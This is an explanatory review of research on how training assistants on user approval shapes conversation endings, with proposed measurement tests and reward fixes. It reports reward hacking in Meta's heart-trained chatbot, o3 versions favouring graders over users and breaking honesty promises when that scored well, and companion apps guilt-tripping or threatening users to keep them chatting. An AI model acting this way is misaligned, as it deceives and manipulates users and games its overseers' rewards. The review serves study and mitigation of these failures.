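advantage of a turn = advantage of the conversation + α × (turn's improvement − average improvement per turn),

where α sets the strength of the correction. The corrections add up to zero over the conversation. A cheerful last message therefore gets extra credit only if it improves the user's state by more than the average turn did.

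*MICA* reports a similar comparison, using the same small model as RLVER and a test of emotional support. One method added up the improvements from all the turns into a single reward, equal to the difference between the user's first and last states. It raised the model's score from 15.7 to 28.2, while a method that also credited each turn raised it to 58.2. In both projects, the model learned much less from a reward for the final state when individual turns weren't credited too. An incentive for good endings may therefore exist in principle but have little effect in training.

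Neither project rewarded the average of the user's states. The nearest test of a turn-by-turn reward is *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant that finds and books trains, hotels and restaurants. After each reply, a simulated user reacted with a positive, neutral or negative emotion, and the training favoured replies that got better reactions than the alternatives.

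Warm closings became more common even though the last turn got no special weight. When real people tried the final system, 22.2% of conversations had a warm closing, compared with 10.2% for a version trained without emotions. We would expect this from an assistant that has learned to be pleasant in every turn. But the final system had also learned to recognise emotions and earned a reward for completing tasks. More of its users were satisfied, which may have prompted the warmer closings.

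### When is the incentive weak?

The incentive weakens when a rating depends on whether the assistant completed the task. Feng and colleagues found that rewarding only positive reactions cut the share of completed tasks from 54.7% to 49.0% with one model, though it raised the share from 47.5% to 49.8% with another. Adding a reward for completing the task raised the first model's share to 58.0%. The assistant can still end cheerfully under this kind of reward, but doing so does little to make up for a failed booking.

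Delayed ratings can have a similar effect. Someone who rates the travel plan after the trip knows whether the trains connected, and probably no longer feels the lift from the goodbye. Few users will return to give a rating, but a developer can also measure what they do later. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several user behaviours over several time periods, instead of one immediate reaction. A closing that pleased users at first but made them less likely to return would then lose some of its advantage. Delay is not a complete solution, because users may return because they remember the conversation as better than it was.

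Many users leave once they have their answer, before the assistant can add a goodbye, so the answer is the ending they experience. These users may also be less likely to rate the conversation. If so, the ratings come mostly from people who stay for the farewell, and a developer who trains on those ratings could overestimate how much other users value a farewell.

Finally, a closing that seems false may not raise the rating and could even lower it. The closest evidence comes from scenes in *EIBench* in which a user pressured the assistant, which had to hold a boundary while keeping the user calm. All 15 models left the simulated users worse off on average. Some wrote long, formulaic replies that sounded polite but did not address the user's concern, and the user often remained frustrated. These scenes did not test closings, and the users were simulated, but a real person whose travel plan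 still has the wrong date might react similarly to a message hoping they have a wonderful trip.

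## Have trained assistants learned to produce such endings?

At least one assistant has. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained versions of the company's chatbot to attract more heart reactions, and the version trained most strongly for this sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. But the experiment doesn't show that a warm goodbye improves people's opinion of a conversation, and there is no comparable evidence about how the leading assistants end conversations. Apps that profit from the time people spend chatting instead have an incentive to prolong conversations, and their chatbots often try to stop people from leaving.

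### Meta's experiment with hearts

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold one of its messages to mark it with a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han and colleagues noticed that users often gave a heart to close a conversation on a pleasant note.

They trained their reward model on a million examples. Each contained one of the chatbot's messages, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label for whether the user had given that message a heart. Because hearts are rare, they added extra hearted messages until these made up a tenth of the examples. Given one new message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at .95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured among real users. However, it was poor at distinguishing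 true answers from false ones.

The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, a model that could already follow instructions. The training combined a helpfulness score with a weight of 0.7, a safety score with a weight of 0.3, and the heart score with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

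| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (19% to 37%). These intervals treat every prompt as independent, although someone who likes giving hearts may have sent many of them. The true uncertainty is therefore greater, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

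The helpfulness scores fell by about 4% for the milder version and 16% for the strongest. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores came from another reward model and have no natural zero. The standard formula for converting such scores into choices between two replies gives a clearer measure. The strongest version scored 0.25 points below the untouched version, which means the reward model would choose a typical reply from the untouched version about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were equally good. Against the milder version, it would do so 52% of the time. Han and colleagues attribute the decline to competition between the two goals, since training more strongly for hearts leaves less room to improve helpfulness.

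The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, although their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled in the milder version and quadrupled in the stronger one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?" When a user repeatedly typed gibberish in one conversation, the stronger version said goodbye every time. The milder version did not repeat itself this way, but it once answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

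Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart in the data used to train the reward model. This may be because a friendly goodbye pleases people, or because people give hearts when they are about to leave, which is also when chatbots say goodbye.

The second explanation is enough to account for the behaviour. During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one the scoring selected. If the reward model had learned to associate farewells with hearts, a reply containing "bye" could score highest even when the user wasn't leaving.

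The extra goodbyes also explain little of the increase in hearts. In the strongest version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each of those replies received twice as many hearts as an average message, the total would rise by only about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. Farewells that don't use the word, such as "take care", would add something, but most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the generally more cheerful tone.

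Shorter conversations are another possibility, because Meta counted hearts per prompt. Suppose a user always gives one heart when leaving. If the conversation shrinks from ten prompts to eight, the rate rises by 25%, although the user likes the chatbot no better. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and says goodbye sooner could well have shorter conversations.

It is also unclear whether a heart on a farewell, like a thumbs-up, was meant for that message or for the whole conversation, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the two can be hard to distinguish with a reward model. The experiment therefore can't test the peak-end rule. The training rewarded messages that looked likely to get a heart, which happened to include goodbyes, whereas RLVER rewarded a good final state in its simulated users.

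Even so, this is the best evidence that training on users' reactions can change how an assistant ends conversations. The three versions differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, and repeated goodbyes became more common as that weight increased. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and found that a lower weight limited it.

### From a habit to an aim

Meta's chatbot could pick up its habit without knowing anything about hearts. A more capable model might learn something more general, which is to work out what its grader wants and provide it. (A grader is whatever process scores a model's answers.)

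Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested OpenAI's o3 for this tendency. It is difficult to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to help its users whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs under which the two aims called for different behaviour.

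They did this by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The choices were stylistic, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither option was better. If both copies wrote code in the style their documents attributed to the grader, they were putting the grader's preference ahead of the user's. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party.

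They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less over training.

Another test involved honesty. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise:

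| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought would score well.

None of this concerns how chats end. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. They suggest that a model might reason about graders in such tasks but rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation. The model versions they tested also lacked the safety training that companies normally add before release.

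If a chat assistant did learn to shape its closings to raise its ratings, they could be harder to spot than those of Meta's chatbot. It would gain nothing by saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish. It might save its warmest endings for conversations that seemed likely to be rated and end the others plainly, though no experiment has tested this.

### When the goal is to keep people talking

A company that earns money from advertising or subscriptions may care more about how long people stay than about how they rate a conversation, which would give it a reason to discourage them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, whose chatbots offer friendship or romance, respond when a user tries to leave.

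The apps can often detect when a user is about to leave, because the user says goodbye. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later". Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and among some of the longest, more than half did.

The researchers then tested six popular apps, sending 200 farewells to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, after which the researchers sent a stock farewell and recorded the reply. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the farewell:

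| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. The average falls to 31% when Flourish is included. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

Flourish is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, so its result fits the idea that commercial incentives produce manipulative endings. But one app is a small comparison group, and Chai, which carries advertising, had far fewer manipulative replies than PolyBuzz. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive character may cling to users because its creator wrote it that way. The audit measured how common the replies were, but it doesn't show whether the companies trained their models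 to produce them.

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4. Participants then sent a farewell, and the chatbot gave either a warm goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

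| Reply to the farewell | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
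| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

(The ordinary goodbye was warm in the first experiment and neutral in the second.)

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer than a warm goodbye did. Hinting that there was one more thing to say had the largest effect. It multiplied the number of messages by more than 14, but only from almost none to between three and four short ones, or less than a minute and a half of extra time. The effect was about the same after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it did not depend on a long relationship with the chatbot.

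People did not seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message, and in about 75% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, but others were hostile, especially after the chatbot had "grabbed" them, and one asked whether it was threatening them. Judging by participants' own reports, enjoyment explained none of the effects. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped to explain why people sent more messages but not why they stayed longer, which fits a brief protest. These explanations are less certain than the effects, because the researchers did not control people's feelings and asked about them only after the chat.

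Going by the last column of the table, grabbing or begging would probably get poor ratings, since many people said these tactics would make them stop using the app. The hint had no detectable drawback, so a company that rewarded both time spent and satisfaction might end up with an assistant that uses such hints. But De Freitas and colleagues did not collect satisfaction ratings, and people who get a hint every day may tire of it.

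Long-term users describe similar pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, so these experiences may be unusually intense.

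Chat logs provide weak evidence that emotional messages prolong conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. But either the user or the chatbot could have written these messages, and people already absorbed in a conversation are probably more likely to turn romantic.

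### How current assistants end their replies

In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained about teasers similar to the most effective reply in the companion experiment. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about a haircut that ended by mentioning one specific mistake stylists make, without saying what it was. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You and It Could Be Costing Your Business* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in mid-March to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing".

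A test in the blog post *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* suggests that teasers come from system prompts rather than training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. Without one, GPT-5 models produced no teasers in 450 answers to a question about raking a yard, although the same question had often produced them on the ChatGPT website. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also tested without system prompts, produced none in 864 answers to more varied questions, so the true rate for that mix of models and questions is probably below 0.4%.

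The timing also suggests a change of instructions. The teasers seem to have appeared in several ChatGPT models at once, and the blogger could produce them on March 16 but not on March 17. Retraining several models would normally take more than a day. The blogger admits that the timing is partly guessed from users' posts, and that training may have made the models unusually likely to produce teasers once a prompt encouraged them.

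The same test found a milder habit that a system prompt can't explain. Many answers ended with an offer to do related work, and the rate varied greatly between models:

| Model | Answers that offered extra work |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 19% |
| Three Claude models | 16–18% |
| Two Gemini models | 6–7% |

Since the models had no system prompt, the offers probably come from training, though not necessarily from user ratings. Annotators may have preferred answers with an offer, or developers may have included offers in the examples the models learned from. The offers can be useful, although not everyone wants them. In *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who prepares teaching materials complains that GPT-5.6 keeps suggesting next steps despite instructions not to.

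These offers keep a conversation open, whereas Meta's heart-trained chatbot asked fewer questions and closed conversations early. A company that wanted people to stay longer would have a reason to encourage such offers. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* reports that OpenAI says it prioritises satisfaction, completed tasks and overall usefulness, and is not trying to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. That would weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, but a focus on satisfaction could strengthen the incentive to end them pleasantly.

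The wording of a closing often fits both incentives. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, classifies phrases such as "I'm always here for you" and "Come back anytime" as engagement hooks. Meta's chatbot often used similar phrases in its goodbyes, telling users it would be there if they needed anything. Its training had rewarded hearts, but someone who saw only those messages might conclude that Meta had trained it to bring people back. Closings can also have causes unrelated to either incentive. For example, BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) reports that Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse.

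No known study connects a leading assistant's closings to the ratings that users give at the end of a chat. The nearest case is the 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company withdrew the update because it was too flattering and agreeable. But this problem affected the assistant's general manner, and the company had changed other things at the same time. To establish a link with closings, a developer would have to train two versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to users' ratings, as Meta did with hearts, and then compare their closings.

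## How can the influence of endings and mood on ratings be measured and reduced?

The most direct way to measure the influence of an ending is to vary it at random and keep the rest of the conversation the same. Reducing that influence is harder, because most corrections address either mood or the extra weight people give to endings, but not both. The correction with the best evidence is to ask for a rating after people know how things turned out, but researchers have tested it on misleading advice, not on pleasant goodbyes.

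### A test with random closings

The test would begin when a user signals that they are finished, for example by writing "thanks, that's everything". Software would then randomly choose a neutral closing, a warm closing or no closing. The neutral closing might be a statement that the itinerary is complete, and the warm one might add good wishes for the trip. With no closing, the rating box would appear straight away. Random assignment would avoid the problem with the Tartan socialbot, where users' own words determined which ending they got.

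The neutral and warm closings should contain the same information, so that they differ only in warmth. Comparing the neutral closing with no closing would show whether people dislike an abrupt end.

Everyone would rate the conversation immediately and again a few days later. If the warm closing raised only the first rating, a passing mood would be a likely explanation, although some users might have forgotten the goodbye. If it raised both, the users probably either enjoyed the conversation more or gave its ending too much weight. The researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by asking a separate group to rate each part of the conversation as it happened.

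Researchers would also check whether the plan worked and compare the effect of a warm closing after successes with its effect after failures. They would count how many people in each group gave a rating, in case the closing affected who answered.

### How many people would it take?

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

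In the largest customer-service experiment by Packard and colleagues, 686 readers rated the warmer calls 0.49 points higher. The standard deviation was about 1.83, so the difference was about 0.27 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that large would take about 220 people per group, or 660 for all three closings.

But those calls were warmer at the start as well as at the end, so a closing alone may have a smaller effect:

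| Difference on a seven-point scale | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.49 | 220 |
| Half as large | 880 |
| A quarter as large | 3,500 |

If only a third of users answered the later survey, the test would need three times as many people at the start. Testing whether a warm closing has a different effect after a failure than after a success would also take more people. If the effect were 0.49 points larger after successes, detecting the difference would take about 440 people in each of four groups (warm or neutral closing, success or failure).

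Even these numbers are small for a popular chatbot, but a company that relied on spontaneous reactions would need far more data. Only about 0.1% of messages in Meta's experiment received a heart, so a test with a million prompts per group barely detected a 9.7% rise. By the same kind of calculation, that test had slightly better than an even chance of detecting a rise of that size, and an 80% chance would require about 1.75 million prompts per group.

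### Changing how people rate

The corrections below differ in which influence they address:

| Correction | Extra weight on the ending | The user's mood |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each message separately | Largely removed | Can still affect each rating |
| Rate the conversation days later | May remain | Should have faded |
| Point out the source of the mood | Remains | Reduced for bad moods, perhaps not for good ones |
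| Have others rate a transcript without the closing | Removed for that closing | Removed |

With separate ratings for each message, the company can either average them itself, so that a goodbye counts no more than any other message, or leave the goodbye out. But Smith and colleagues point out that some faults, such as repetition and contradiction, appear only over several messages. Each part of a travel plan might look fine by itself, even if the hotel booked for Thursday is in a city the user leaves on Wednesday. In their comparison of methods, judging whole conversations worked best when the differences between two chatbots appeared only after several turns.

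Voluntary reactions to individual messages are a poor substitute for asking users about every message. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's social chatbots often skipped the thumbs-up for an early clarifying question and gave it to the final, concrete answer. A clarifying question may therefore get no credit even if it made the final answer possible. A reward model trained on these reactions learned to score long answers higher than clarifying questions.

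Delaying a rating lets the user's mood fade and may also weaken the recency effect. Earlier psychology research, summarised by Smith and colleagues, found that this effect is stronger when people judge immediately. But users then have to rely on memory, which may still give the ending extra weight, and the few who reply may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

Instead of surveying users, a company can track whether they come back. Han and colleagues found that new users who marked a ten-percentage-point larger share of messages with a heart had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that whatever led users to mark messages with a heart also brought them back.

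### Rating again once the outcome is known

A later rating is more useful if the user has learned something in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version on feedback given right after a conversation and another on feedback given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. A language model played both the customers and the evaluators during training.

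The researchers then recruited 200 people, assigned half to each version, and gave them requirements such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchase.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
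|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and positive for buying a suitable product, with a higher score the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. The version trained on immediate feedback therefore left people worse off, on average, than buying nothing would have, yet its first ratings were as good as the other version's. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

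This is strong evidence that a rating given at the end of a chat can miss a serious failure. It is weaker evidence about mood, because participants gave the second rating after learning the outcome, not after waiting several days. They were also shopping for invented needs, and the experiment did not vary the closings.

A travel company could use the same idea without waiting for the trip. It could check the itinerary against the timetable, tell the user that one connection leaves only eight minutes to cross Paris, and then ask for a rating. The information has to come from a source the assistant's messages can't influence. If the company only asked users to imagine how the trip would go, a reassuring goodbye could still make them too optimistic.

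### Reminders and independent raters

A survey could ask about the goodbye before asking about the service, much as the interviewer in the 1983 experiment mentioned the weather first. But that reminder changed only the ratings of people in bad moods, so it may not correct for a cheerful goodbye. The test with random closings could check this by asking half the users about the goodbye first.

Using independent raters avoids the influence of the user's mood. In the customer-service research, two judges read a transcript of each call to the retailer, recorded whether the employee had solved the problem, and discussed any disagreements. Raters could judge chatbot conversations the same way, with the goodbye removed. The company should also remove the user's final thanks, which would reveal how satisfied they were, but keep any useful information from the closing.

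One rater per conversation may not be enough. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies. Training a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed raised its accuracy on other unanimous pairs from 67% to 71%. But its accuracy measured against one randomly chosen annotator stayed at 59%, because single opinions were too inconsistent to show the improvement.

Outsiders also don't know what a particular user wanted. Wang and colleagues found that general-purpose AI judges' scores correlated at only .13 to .21 with users' ratings of messages. A judge that had studied the user's earlier ratings reached .36, but simply looking up a score from the same user's history reached .33. Independent raters are therefore more useful for checking whether a plan works than for estimating how much someone liked it.

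### Changing what training rewards

Better ratings would help training too, but a developer can also change how much the ratings count. The simplest approach is to add them to a helpfulness score with a small weight:

reward = helpfulness + w × predicted approval.

A lower w limited the excessive goodbyes in Meta's experiment but did not eliminate them. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, which they have not tested, that would count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. An example with invented scores shows the difference. Here w is 0.3, and the stricter rule requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.5:

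| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted approval | Weighted reward | Reward under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To gibberish: asks what the user meant | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| To gibberish: says a warm goodbye | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| To "thanks, bye": says a plain goodbye | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| To "thanks, bye": says a warm goodbye | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Simple weighting favors the unnecessary goodbye whenever w is above 0.25. A developer could choose a lower weight, but it would have to be lower still if the goodbye were more appealing or reduced helpfulness less. The stricter rule blocks this goodbye at any weight.

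When the user is leaving, the warm goodbye is preferred either way. That may be harmless, but a polite goodbye also counts as a helpful reply to "thanks" when the assistant's travel plan has the wrong date. To stop a pleasant closing from making up for a failed task, the condition would have to depend on whether the assistant completed the task, not on how helpful its last message was.

In the closest test of such a rule, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and keep its responses under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model learned to be brief much more easily than to be correct, just as sounding cheerful is probably easier to learn than planning a trip well. Cutting the weight on brevity to three-quarters or half had little effect on how often responses were too long, but cutting it to a quarter made a clear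 difference.

The researchers then rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. They tried this with GRPO, which adds the rewards together before comparing responses, and with their own method, GDPO, which first puts each reward on a common scale. These are the results on problems from a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training method | Brevity reward | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
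|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Always counts | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Always counts | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition made the model more accurate here but also led to more long responses. Across all five sets of problems, GDPO produced more consistent gains. With GRPO, accuracy fell slightly on three of the other four sets, so a condition may not be enough by itself. A condition is also easier to apply in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In a chat, another model usually has to estimate helpfulness, and the assistant might learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

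Nie and colleagues did not use predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, partly because thumbs-ups clustered around farewells. They used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies, and the best replies became training examples. This probably weakens the incentive to end on a high note, but a warm closing can still help a reply be chosen.

### Why banning phrases is not enough

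A developer could also penalise phrases such as "bye" and "sending love". That would make those phrases rarer, but if the reward model still gave high scores to warm farewells, the assistant could switch to "take care" or "safe travels". Each new penalty would favour the highest-scoring phrase not yet penalised. The penalties would also discourage goodbyes to people who were actually leaving.

Phrase filters reduce the use of the phrases they target. Nie and colleagues wrote a program that removed overused expressions such as "OMG" from training examples and prompts, and these expressions became 60% less common in real conversations. But that result doesn't show whether other expressions replaced them.

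Hiding a feature from the reward model may not be enough either. In another experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They concluded that the model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so a developer may also have to remove unwanted closings from the training prompts.

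A more promising approach is to change the comparisons used to train the reward model. Nie and colleagues already discard some pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't treat these features as signs of quality. A developer could do the same with closings by keeping only pairs that end about equally warmly. The reward model would then be less likely to learn that a warm ending predicts approval, however that ending is worded.
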